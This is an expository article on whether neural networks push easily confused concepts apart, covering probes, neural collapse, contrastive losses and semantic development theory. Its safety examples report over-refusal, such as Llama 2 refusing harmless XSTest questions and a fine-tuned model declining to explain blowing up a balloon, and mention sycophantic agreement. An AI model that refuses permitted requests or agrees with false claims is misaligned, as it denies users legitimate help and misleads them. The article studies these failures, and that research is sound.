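# Do neural networks push easily confused concepts apart, and does it matter for safety?

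## What it means for a network to keep two concepts apart

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine how each layer computes its list, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The list that an intermediate layer computes for an input is called a representation of that input. If two inputs have nearly the same representation at some layer, the layers after it will treat them nearly alike.

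This matters for AI safety because language models, the networks behind chatbots, often have to respond differently to inputs that look very similar. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of test questions for chatbots, pairs a request to kill a Python process with a request to kill a person. A model should answer the first, because "killing" a process means forcing a running program to stop, and refuse the second. Researchers disagree about whether training pushes such concepts apart inside the network or leaves them close together because they are alike.

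### Representations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one representation for each token at every layer. A representation is a vector, a list of usually thousands of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Suppose a layer had only two dimensions, with a request about how to kill a process at (3, −1) and a request about how to kill a person at (3, 1). The first number represents what the requests share, a how-to question with the verb "kill", and the second represents harmfulness.

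A concept can appear in this space as a cluster, a region where the representations of similar inputs gather, or as a direction, along which a representation moves as the concept becomes more strongly present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear when every feature of the input has its own direction and the representation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. In the two-number layer, harmfulness is the vertical direction. Many concepts behave like this, but *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several exceptions, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

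Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The two "kill" requests have a cosine similarity of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, which is high because the part they share is larger than the part that differs.

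The difference-in-means direction isolates that difference. It is the average representation of many harmful requests minus the average representation of many harmless ones. In the example here, (3, 1) − (3, −1) = (0, 2), so the shared 3 cancels. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes this direction from 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts and scales it to length one.

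A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in a representation by a fitted weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the method to Alain and Bengio (2016). If a probe sorts new process requests from new person requests, the representations contain the distinction in a form that a weighted sum can detect. Failure is harder to interpret, because the network may represent the same information in terms the researchers haven't tried. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that classified discs as black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes that classified them as "my disc" or "your disc" reached 99%.

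AUROC measures how well a score, such as a probe's total, ranks examples. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging requests, so a probe can rank every harmful request above every harmless one and still flag them all if the threshold is too low.

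Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model does. The researcher multiplies the direction by a chosen strength and adds it to the model's representations while the model runs. For example, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) does this at a single layer as the model writes its answer. If adding the harmfulness direction makes a model refuse to explain how to stop a Python process, that direction has some influence on refusal.

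### Three meanings of "push apart"

Someone who writes that a network pushes two concepts apart may be making any of these claims:

- The concepts are separable: a simple classifier can tell their representations apart, whatever the cause.
- They are separated by training: they lie further apart, relative to their spread, than they did before training or before some stage of it.
- They are repelled: although they are near neighbours, meaning that their inputs look alike or occur in similar contexts, they lie further apart than unrelated concepts do.

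A two-dimensional example shows how much these can differ. It includes a third kind of request, for a bread recipe, centred at (−5, 0) before training. Each kind forms a round, bell-shaped cloud of points, and the spread is the cloud's standard deviation. The table shows three imaginary networks, and the last column gives the share of "kill" requests that the best straight line puts on the correct side.

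| Network | Process to person | Spread | Distance ÷ spread | Either one to bread | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling, before training | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 8.1 | 98% |
| Rescaling, after | 4 | 1 | 4 | 16.1 | 98% |
| Tightening, before training | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8.1 | 69% |
| Tightening, after | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 8.1 | 98% |
| Repelling, before training | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8.1 | 69% |
| Repelling, after | 12 | 0.5 | 24 | 10 | 100% |

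In the rescaling network, the concepts are separable throughout, but training doesn't make them more so, because it doubles every number and therefore doubles both the distance between the concepts and their spread. In the tightening network, the centres never move, but training separates the concepts by shrinking the clouds until they hardly overlap. The concepts are still not repelled, because bread is four times as far from either "kill" request as the two requests are from each other. The requests end up farther from each other than from bread only in the repelling network, where their centres finish at (3, −6) and (3, 6). If those centres had stopped at heights of −4.6 and 4.6, all three distances would be 9.2, and the requests would be strongly separated but not repelled.

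*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search for interpretable features in three language models and in copies of the same designs with random weights. The trained models had AUROC scores between 0.76 and 0.84, and the random copies scored between 0.60 and 0.68. Even the random copies scored well above 0.5, the value for guessing, because similarities between the input tokens survive the random layers. Without the random copies as a starting point for comparison, a study would have credited training with the trained models' whole margin over guessing.

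The clearest measurement of repulsion comes from brains. In *Abrupt hippocampal remapping signals resolution of memory interference*, Wanjia, Favila and colleagues (2021) scanned 31 people as they learned to associate pictures of scenes with objects. The scenes came in lookalike pairs, such as two lighthouses. The researchers subtracted the similarity of brain activity for unrelated scenes from that for paired scenes, so a score below zero meant that the lookalikes were repelled. In one part of the hippocampus, a region central to memory, the score fell to −0.008 when people learned to tell the two apart. The effect was small, and it did not appear in the early visual cortex, where lookalikes stayed more similar than unrelated scenes.

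There is some reason to doubt that artificial networks would do this by default. *A neural network model of differentiation and integration of competing memories* argues that error-correcting learning alone cannot account for such findings. Its model adds a rule based on how active a competing memory is. Moderate activity weakens the memory's links to shared units, high activity strengthens them, and low activity leaves them unchanged. Language models learn by reducing error, and their usual training has no such rule.

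### Why near neighbours are the hard case

Photographs of cats differ from photographs of trucks in outline, texture, colour and setting, and a network can use any of these to sort them. The two "kill" requests have the same grammar and verb, and only the object of the verb distinguishes them. A model that relies on the verb will misclassify one of them.

Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is a common error called over-refusal. Meta's Llama 2, run with its original standing instructions, refused outright 38% of the 250 harmless questions in XSTest. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to oversensitivity to particular words. Llama 2 dates from 2023, but the mechanism is still easy to reproduce. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned a newer Llama model on a small set of safety examples. It then declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, much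 as it did for a house.

In other pairs, no single word shows which concept is present. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses prompts that name the same event or institution, where the harmless version asks for a factual explanation and the harmful one asks the model to advocate or persuade. Sycophantic agreement is even harder to distinguish from agreement with a true claim, because the reply can be word for word the same. A model may tell a user "yes, that's right" because the claim is true, or it may say so about a false claim that it would have corrected if asked neutrally.

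Near neighbours also make better tests. The 900 prompts used to find the refusal direction described above came from two unrelated collections, one of harmful requests and one of everyday instructions. These collections differ in topic and phrasing as well as in harmfulness, and the subtraction keeps all of those differences. A matched pair, two inputs that differ in the concept under test and as little else as possible, avoids most of this problem. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting one representation from the other cancels the common subject and sentence form and leaves mainly the difference between true and false.

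### The competing views

One view holds that training separates whatever the loss requires the network to distinguish. The final layer computes its answer from weighted sums of the representation, so two requests that call for different answers have to fall on different sides of some boundary. The usual loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training keeps pushing them apart even after every answer is right. Pairs that the network still confuses contribute most to the loss and so get the strongest push. The extreme case is neural collapse, a late state of a classifier in which each class shrinks to a point and all the points are equally far apart (Kothapalli, 2022, *Neural Collapse*). Pictures of cars would then be as far from pictures of trucks as from pictures of dogs (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026, *Structure Before Collapse*). On this view, the two "kill" requests should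 move apart once training rewards answering one and refusing the other.

On the opposing view, related things stay close because the data make them alike. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, and passages with similar meanings tend to have similar continuations. When two passages have the same likely next words, one representation can serve both without increasing error. A shortage of dimensions adds to the effect. When Elhage and colleagues made small networks store more features than they had dimensions (superposition), the networks placed features that usually occur together at right angles if there was space, and otherwise as close together as possible. On this account, the process and person requests should stay close together and differ along some narrow direction, much like (3, −1) and (3, 1).

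Sceptics distrust the measurements that both sides rely on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper reports that a probe on a language model with random weights could still predict, with better than trivial accuracy, whether a sentence from a film review was favourable. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes on a safety task, telling malicious prompts from benign ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, but a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84 and 100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of harmless XSTest questions like the one about the Python process.

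That is strong evidence against those probes but weaker evidence against separation itself, because the malicious and benign prompts came from different sources and a probe could have learned the difference in style. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) instead compares harmful requests with closely matched harmless ones. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the two groups still lie about five spreads apart along the harmfulness direction.

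What divides these positions comes down to four questions:

- When does separation happen? If related concepts start out close and move apart later, each of the main views may be right about a different stage of training. Zhao and colleagues found that order in small networks that learned artificial languages.
- Are the measurements sound? A probe's accuracy means little without something to compare it with, such as a network with random weights or a classifier that sees only the words. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires its probes on one moral-judgment dataset to beat a word-frequency classifier by at least ten percentage points.
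- Does behaviour depend on the separation? Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, which a probe can detect, from its use by later layers, which takes an intervention such as steering to establish. In GPT-OSS the harmfulness direction is nearly at right angles to the one that governs refusal, with a cosine of 0.16, so a clear distinction at one point in the model need not settle what the model does.
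- Does more separation help? Adding pairs on the same topic to the training data sharply reduced false refusals in the *Safety for Whom?* experiments. A change in behaviour does not reveal whether the concepts moved further apart inside the network, or whether moving them further still would make the model any safer.

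## The view that training drives confusable concepts apart

The argument that training separates confusable concepts starts from the arithmetic of the usual loss. A classifier with K classes stores one vector for each class. To sort an input, it computes a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's representation for each class, with the class vector as the weights. Each sum is a logit, the raw score of that class. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

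p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The cross-entropy loss on an example is −log p_c, where p_c is the probability the network assigns to the correct class c, so the loss is small when that probability is high. Language models also end by assigning probabilities to classes, with one class for each possible next token.

### The push from the cross-entropy loss

Suppose a network processes a photo of a cat and computes logits of 3.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and −1 for truck. To lower the loss, training raises the cat logit in proportion to 1 − p_c, where p_c is the probability the network gives to cat, and lowers every other logit in proportion to that class's probability. The table shows the probabilities at this point and later, when the dog logit has fallen to 0.

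| Class | Logit | Probability | Later logit | Later probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 3.0 | 0.62 | 3.0 | 0.94 |
| Dog | 2.5 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Truck | −1 | 0.01 | −1 | 0.02 |

At first, the push on the dog logit is about 33 times the push on the truck logit. Training needs no separate signal that dog is the likelier mistake, because the network's probabilities already reflect this. Later, the push on the dog logit falls to an eighth of its initial size and is less than three times the push on the truck logit.

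The logits depend on the representation and the class vectors, so these are what actually move. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, split the movement of the representation into a pull towards the correct class vector, with weight 1 − p_c, and a push away from each wrong class vector, with weight p_k. Since 1 − p_c is the sum of the wrong probabilities, the two parts combine into one expression:

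movement of h = Σ p_k (w_c − w_k), summed over the wrong classes k

Here h is the representation and w_k is the vector of class k. Each wrong class moves the representation in the direction from its own vector to the correct class's vector. For instance, suppose the class vectors are (2.75, 1) for cat, (2.75, −1) for dog and (−1, 0) for truck, and the photo's representation is (1, 0.25). These values give the logits above, and the formula moves the representation by (0.04, 0.76) times the step size. Almost all of the movement is in the second coordinate, the only one in which cat and dog differ. Their shared 2.75 cancels, much as the shared part of the two "kill" requests cancels in a difference-in-means direction.

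The effect is weaker than the probabilities alone suggest, because the wrong class most similar to the correct one has the largest p_k but the shortest difference w_c − w_k. In the example, the cat vector is 2 units from the dog vector and 3.9 from the truck vector, so dog contributes about 17 times as much movement as truck, although its probability is 33 times as high. If two class vectors were identical, the wrong one would not move the representation at all until the vectors separated. Training separates them by pulling each vector towards its own class's examples and pushing it away from the other's.

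### What happens after every answer is right

The network classified the cat photo correctly from the start, since the cat logit was 3.0 and the dog logit was 2.5. The loss was still 0.49, and it fell to 0.07 as the dog logit dropped. With two classes and a gap of m between their logits, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) and the push is 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. Because the push never reaches zero, the gap keeps widening after the network stops making errors, but more and more slowly.

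A network can widen the gaps between its logits without changing any angles. For example, doubling all three logits, to 6, 5 and −2, cuts the loss on the cat photo from 0.49 to 0.31. Most training limits this growth with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Once length is penalized, the network can reduce the loss further only by changing the angles between classes.

K directions can point only so far apart. If K vectors have length 1, the squared length of their sum is K plus the sum of the cosines for all K(K − 1) ordered pairs. A squared length cannot be negative, so the average cosine cannot be lower than −1/(K − 1). For two classes this minimum is −1, which means they point in opposite directions. For three it is −1/2, an angle of 120 degrees, and for ten it is −1/9, about 96 degrees.

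Leaving cat close to dog raises the loss far more than moving both further from truck lowers it, because of the exponentials in the loss. Suppose each example lies exactly on its class vector and each logit is five times the cosine. With cat and dog 60 degrees apart and truck 150 degrees from both, the average loss is 0.053, and nearly all of it comes from the cat and dog photos. With all three classes 120 degrees apart, the average loss is 0.0011, about 48 times lower.

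The best arrangement therefore has equal lengths and equal angles, with every pairwise cosine equal to −1/(K − 1). Mathematicians call it a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. For three classes it is an equilateral triangle centered on the origin, and for four it is a regular tetrahedron.

### Neural collapse in image classifiers

Real networks come close to this arrangement. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three standard image network designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to the thousand classes of ImageNet. They trained 480 models, using up to 25 learning rates for each combination of design and dataset. Training ran for 300 or 350 passes through the data and continued well after accuracy on the training images had reached 99.9% (99.6%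 for ImageNet).

They called four changes in the last hidden layer "neural collapse." In the formulas, μ_k is the mean representation of class k, and μ_G is the mean over all classes.

- Variability collapse (NC1): the examples of each class converge on their class mean. The within-class covariance Σ_W, which is the average of (h − μ_k)(h − μ_k)ᵀ over all examples, goes to zero.
- Convergence to a simplex ETF (NC2): the distances ‖μ_k − μ_G‖ become equal, and the cosine between μ_k − μ_G and μ_j − μ_G goes to −1/(K − 1) for every pair of classes.
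- Self-duality (NC3): the class vectors line up with the class means. If W stacks the class vectors and M stacks the centred means, W/‖W‖ and M/‖M‖ become the same matrix.
- Nearest class centre (NC4): the class with the highest logit becomes the class whose mean is closest, so the network's decision reduces to finding the smallest ‖h − μ_k‖.

Papyan and colleagues proved that if the examples have collapsed and their class means form a simplex ETF, the best linear classifier for those means also has the last two properties.

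CIFAR-10, one of the seven datasets, has ten classes, including cats, dogs and trucks. Under full collapse, every pair of class means has a cosine of −1/9, and the distance between any two means is 1.49 times each one's distance from the centre, so the cat mean is as far from the dog mean as it is from the truck mean.

All of this describes the training images. A network can still confuse new examples of two classes that are as far apart as geometry allows on the training data. The ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes, classified over 99.9% of its training images correctly but only 66% of its test images. Training past zero error raised test accuracy by a median of 0.35 percentage points across the 21 combinations of network and dataset. Accuracy fell in three of them, most sharply for DenseNet on ImageNet, from 65.0% to 62.4%. The median probably overstates the benefit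 of late training, because the researchers chose the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy at the end of the run.

Training does not cause all of the tightening. Kothapalli recounts a result by Giryes and colleagues (2016) that a shallow network with random weights already shrinks the angles within a class faster than the angles between classes. In practice, training also moves classifiers towards collapse without fully reaching it. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2023), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, point out that measured distances from the collapsed state level off above zero in every experimental paper on the subject. One reason is that the representations a late layer receives limit what it can do. They modelled this limit by adding a penalty for moving representations away from those of an earlier layer, and proved that the spread within classes still shrinks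 from one layer to the next.

### The unconstrained features model

In *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) proposed the unconstrained features model to explain why such different networks end up alike. The model leaves out everything before the last hidden layer and treats the representation of each training example as a set of numbers that training can adjust freely. The justification for this simplification is that a large enough network can map any training input to almost any point.

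Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, studied the version closest to ordinary training. It minimises the average cross-entropy loss plus weight decay on the class vectors, the representations and the bias terms (constants added to the logits). They made three assumptions:

- Every class has the same number of examples.
- The layer has at least as many dimensions as there are classes.
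- Each example has one fixed label.

Under these conditions they proved that simplex ETFs, with all examples of a class at one point, are the only arrangements with the lowest possible loss. They also proved that, with at least one dimension to spare, every other point where the slope is zero is a saddle, which training can escape because some direction leads downhill. The result doesn't depend much on the choice of loss, since *Are All Losses Created Equal* (2022) extends it to label smoothing and focal loss, two common variants of cross-entropy.

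The third assumption is weaker than it sounds, because the labels need not be correct. Zhu and colleagues assigned labels to images at random, and large networks still collapsed. Photos of a cat and a truck with the same label converged to the same point, while two cat photos with different labels moved apart. This weakens the case for treating collapse as evidence that a network has understood a distinction, because the final geometry of the training examples reflects how people labelled them and would look the same if the labels were meaningless.

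The first assumption matters more for rare concepts. When some classes have far fewer examples than others, the vectors of the rare classes can end up close together or even merge, which is called minority collapse. Yang and colleagues trace this to the balance of forces on each class vector. A rare class's own few examples pull on its vector, and the examples of all other classes push it away. This push separates common classes, but two rare classes get nearly the same push from the same large classes, so their vectors drift in nearly the same direction. Yang and colleagues propose setting the class vectors to a simplex ETF before training and keeping them fixed. In the simplified model, the representations then collapse onto that frame however uneven the class sizes are, and in experiments the method improved accuracy on several imbalanced datasets.

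As for the second assumption, a simplex ETF needs only K − 1 dimensions, because its K vectors sum to zero and the last one is therefore determined by the others. With fewer dimensions, K vectors cannot all have pairwise cosines of −1/(K − 1), and some pairs must lie closer together than others.

### What recent proofs have added

For several years, the main objection to the unconstrained features model was that it treats representations as free variables, whereas in a real network they depend on the data and the weights of all the earlier layers. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) answered much of this objection in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*. They proved that when a deep ResNet or transformer (the design behind language models) reaches the lowest possible value of its loss plus weight decay, its last layer is approximately collapsed.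 The remaining distance from exact collapse shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of layers. The intuition is that a deep network can move each example to its ideal place in many tiny steps, and the total weight decay penalty on those steps is close to zero.

Súkeník and colleagues' proof describes the lowest point of the training loss, but it does not show that training reaches that point. They also trained networks of 2 to 34 blocks on images and film reviews, and the deeper networks showed more collapse. For transformers, their theorem requires that identical contexts always have the same label. This is realistic for a model that classifies text as harmful or harmless, but not for language pretraining, where one context can have many continuations.

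Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, studied the path that training takes in the unconstrained model without weight decay. The loss in this setting has no minimum at any finite distance, because larger logits always reduce it further. Earlier work had shown that training approaches some balanced arrangement, but had not ruled out that this was a saddle point. Garrod and colleagues gave the first proof that training with cross-entropy on more than two classes leads to neural collapse. Their proof covers one special family of starting weights, built from a pattern of plus and minus ones, and requires the number of classes to be a power of two.

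The same analysis shows that separation is not always steady. With eight or more classes, Garrod and colleagues found starting points from which the network first moves away from collapse, by the usual measures, and only later towards it. Movement also slows exponentially as the logits grow, so a network with an unlucky start can stay near an uncollapsed arrangement throughout any practical training run. They argue that small random starting weights steer training away from such arrangements, which would explain why experimenters rarely see them. Still, the guarantee applies only in the limit of endless training, and real runs stop well before that.

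### Contrastive learning applies the push to individual examples

Contrastive learning does not need the labels that classifiers use to separate classes. For images, the usual method is to make two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. Training pulls the two copies (a positive pair) together and pushes them away from copies of all other pictures (the negatives).

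The standard loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018. For one example, called the anchor, let s₊ be its cosine similarity to its matching copy and s_j its similarity to negative j. The loss is:

L = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)) ]

Here τ is the temperature, which the researcher chooses. This is the cross-entropy loss again, with the other pictures as the wrong classes and similarity divided by temperature as the logit, so the push on each negative follows the same rule. Wang and Liu (2020) show in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* that this push is proportional to exp(s_j/τ), and that the pushes on all the negatives add up to the pull on the positive pair.

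The temperature controls how unevenly training pushes negatives away from the anchor. Suppose one negative has a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor and another has a similarity of 0.2. At a temperature of 0.1, the first gets exp(0.6/0.1), or about 403, times the push on the second. At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio is only about 3.3. As the temperature approaches zero, the push concentrates on the nearest negative, and as the temperature grows without limit, the push becomes equal for all negatives.

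Researchers call the negatives with the highest similarity hard negatives, and Wang and Liu tested whether the method works because it pushes hardest on them. They replaced InfoNCE with a simple loss that pushes equally on all negatives, and compared the representations using linear probes. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 74.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 75.1% to 48.1% on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. They then applied the simple loss to only the 4,095 nearest negatives, about 8% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Accuracy recovered to 84.8% on CIFAR-10 and 74.3% on the ImageNet subset. This is good evidence for the view that training works by separating near neighbours, because the only change to the simple loss was which negatives it pushed on. InfoNCE's exponential wasn't needed as long as the loss pushed on the examples that are easiest to confuse.

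### When the push breaks up real similarity

Wang and Isola (2020) described contrastive learning in terms of two properties. Alignment means the two copies of a picture lie close together, and uniformity means all the representations spread evenly over a sphere. They measured uniformity by log E[exp(−t‖f(x) − f(y)‖²)], where f(x) and f(y) are the representations of two random examples, E is the average over such pairs and t is a positive constant. Close pairs contribute most to the average, so the value drops as the points spread out.

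Perfect uniformity would be bad. The loss treats photos of two different cats as negatives, just as it does a cat and a truck, and it pushes the cats apart harder because they are much more similar. Wang and Liu measured the harm at several temperatures on the hundred-class ImageNet subset. In the table, a higher uniformity score means a more even spread (the sign is reversed from the formula above), and the last column gives the average similarity between pictures of the same class.

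| Temperature | Accuracy | Uniformity | Similarity within a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 71.5% | 3.92 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 75.1% | 3.69 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 69.0% | 3.32 | 0.43 |
| 1.0 | 63.6% | 3.08 | 0.46 |

More separation improved the representations up to a point and then made them worse. At the lowest temperature, the representations of pictures from the same class were hardly more similar than those of random pictures, and accuracy was lower. At the highest, pictures from the same class stayed similar, but the representations as a whole were too close together. The best results on all four datasets came at temperatures of 0.2 or 0.3.

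Labels remove part of this problem. The supervised contrastive loss treats every example with the anchor's label as a positive and averages the InfoNCE term over all of them:

L = −(1/|P|) Σ_p log [ exp(s_p/τ) / Σ_a exp(s_a/τ) ]

Here P is the set of examples that share the anchor's label, p runs over that set and a runs over all examples except the anchor. The loss now pulls photos of different cats together, while a dog that resembles a cat remains a hard negative. Once each class has shrunk to a point, the loss depends only on the angles between classes. As before, close pairs raise the loss more than distant pairs lower it, so with balanced classes and enough dimensions, a simplex ETF gives the lowest loss.

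*When Softmax Fails at the Top* (Erol, Evren and colleagues, 2026) questions whether InfoNCE treats the hardest negatives correctly. Softmax depends only on differences between similarities, so it treats a step from 0.90 to 0.95 like a step from 0.20 to 0.25. But cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, and the first step halves the remaining distance to that limit. The paper found that the highest similarities in a trained network thin out towards 1 in a way that the statistical model behind softmax doesn't fit. Its alternative loss blends in a term for the distance to 1 when many of an anchor's negatives are close to 1, and otherwise leaves InfoNCE unchanged. This loss gave consistent improvements on five image benchmarks. The exponential weighting from 2018 therefore has no special status, and it fits worst at the highest similarities, where confusable concepts lie.

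A second 2026 result is more of a challenge to the idea that contrastive training pushes everything apart. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) assume that a few hidden factors, such as an object's shape and position, generate the data. They study when training recovers the distances between examples in terms of those factors, and find that it depends on the positive pairs. If any two examples can form a positive pair, and the chance falls with distance along a particular bell-shaped curve, then with unlimited negatives the network with the lowest InfoNCE loss reproduces the original distances exactly, though the whole arrangement may be rotated or reflected. Similar examples stay close because they are often paired, and the pull between them balances the push.

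Real training pairs are rarely so varied. Cropping and recolouring a photo of a cat never produces a dog, so training never pulls the two together. Zaliaduonis and colleagues proved that, with restricted pairs like these, a network that distorts the original distances can achieve a lower loss than any network that preserves them. So whether contrastive training keeps two related concepts together or drives them apart depends largely on which pairs the researcher treats as matches. This matters for safety methods that use contrastive losses, because their designers choose the pairs.

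These proofs concern idealised losses. *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) gives a related theory for very large batches and very low temperatures, but it does not explain how actual training moves through the landscape it describes. Wang and Liu's measurements are a better guide to ordinary networks, though they come only from images.

### Separation without repulsion

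Both kinds of loss separate only what the training signal distinguishes. Suppose a classifier has just two labels, "answer" and "refuse". Full collapse would put the question about killing a process at the same point as the request for a bread recipe, and the question about killing a person at the opposite point. That layer would no longer distinguish the process question from the bread request. The two "kill" questions would be further apart than the process question and the bread request, which could look like repulsion. But the question about killing a person would be just as far from the bread request. A fair test of repulsion therefore has to compare easily confused concepts that have different labels with unrelated concepts that also have different labels.

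On that test, cross-entropy should leave dog and truck equally far from cat. The dog logit gets a stronger push than the truck logit only while it is higher, and the pushes are equal when the logits are level. If dog moved further from cat than truck was, truck would get the stronger push until the distances were equal again. These pushes balance at the equal spacing of the simplex ETF. Training clearly separates the near neighbours, which start out closer together than other pairs and end up no closer. But a fully collapsed network would score exactly zero on the measure that Wanjia and colleagues used in the hippocampus, where lookalike scenes became less similar than unrelated ones.

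## The view that related concepts stay close

On the opposing view, a network's representations reflect the similarities in what it has to predict, so two concepts that require nearly the same output stay close. Full neural collapse leaves cats as far from dogs as from trucks because the labels have nothing in common. But most of what networks learn to predict has more structure. For example, cats and dogs both have fur and four legs, so a network that predicts these traits has to give similar outputs for both.

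### Coarse distinctions come first

The clearest mathematical account of this view is in Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018). They studied deep linear networks, which pass an input through layers of weights with no other operation in between. Their network takes an item x, computes a hidden representation h = W₁x and predicts the item's properties as W₂h. A single layer could compute the same predictions, but the predictions develop differently during training when there are two layers, and the researchers found an exact solution for how they develop.

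The example below extends one of theirs. Each of the four items has one property common to all of them, one found only in its kingdom, and one unique to it.

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

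A singular value decomposition writes such a table as a sum of simple patterns called modes. Each mode links a grouping of the items to the properties that go with it, and its singular value measures how much of the table it accounts for. This table is regular enough that counting shared properties gives the answer. Each item has three properties, shares two with the other member of its kingdom and shares one with each member of the other kingdom. The singular values are the square roots of these sums:

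- All four items together: 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, which gives √7, or about 2.65.
- Animals against plants: 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, which gives √3, or about 1.73.
- Canary against salmon: 3 − 2 = 1, which gives 1.
- Oak against rose: 3 − 2 = 1, which also gives 1.

The animal–plant contrast has a larger singular value because of the "moves" and "has roots" rows. Without those two rows, its singular value would be 1, the same as for the finer contrasts.

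When training starts from small random weights, the network learns each mode separately. The strength a of a mode grows from its starting value a₀ to its singular value s along an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s·exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here t is time and τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. A mode that starts at a small strength ε comes within ε of its final value after about (τ/s)·ln(s/ε), so learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the singular value s. With ε = 0.001, the network takes about 3.0τ to learn what all four items share, 4.3τ to separate animals from plants, and 6.9τ to separate the canary from the salmon. A single-layer network would learn all three at nearly the same time.

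An item's hidden coordinate in each mode is √a times its place in that grouping. The distances between hidden representations follow from this.

| Time | Canary to salmon | Canary to oak | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 2τ | 0.32 | 0.83 | 2.6 |
| 4τ | 1.22 | 1.57 | 1.3 |
| End | 1.41 | 1.65 | 1.2 |

Canary starts as far from salmon as from oak. The animals then move away from the plants while canary and salmon are still close together, and canary and salmon separate later. At the end of training, canary is still closer to salmon than to oak, so training has separated canary and salmon without repelling them.

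Partway through training, the network makes an error it did not make at the start. When it has learned the two broadest modes but not the contrast between canary and salmon, it predicts "flies" with a strength of 0.5 for both animals. The prediction for salmon falls back to zero only when the network learns that contrast. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to young children's belief that worms have bones. A language model that has learned what violent requests have in common, but not what sets a question about a computer process apart from them, would be in a similar position.

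After training, concepts that are similar in the data are also similar in the hidden representations, but less so. As lists of properties, canary and salmon have a cosine similarity of 0.67, and canary and oak have 0.33. In the hidden representations, these similarities are 0.37 and 0.14. In general, if the network solves the task with the smallest possible weights, the matrix of similarities between its outputs is the square of the matrix of similarities between its hidden representations. Training from small initial weights leads close to this solution. Networks that start from large weights can make the same predictions with a different hidden geometry, so correct predictions alone do not guarantee that related concepts stay close.

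Some distinctions are too weakly supported for the network to learn at all. For a category that noise partly hides, Saxe and colleagues derived a measure called coherence:

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × K_o·K_f / √(N_o·N_f)

The category has K_o of the N_o items and K_f of the N_f features. Each of its features occurs with probability p in the category's own items and q in other items. If the category's coherence, C, is 1 or less, the network learns nothing about the category. For example, with 1,000 items, 1,600 features and a value of 1 for the term in square brackets, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of 1.26 and can be learned, but a category of 30 items and 30 features has a coherence of 0.71 and can't. By this measure, a network could never learn to separate similar concepts that differ in only a few unreliable features, however long it trains.

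### From properties to next words

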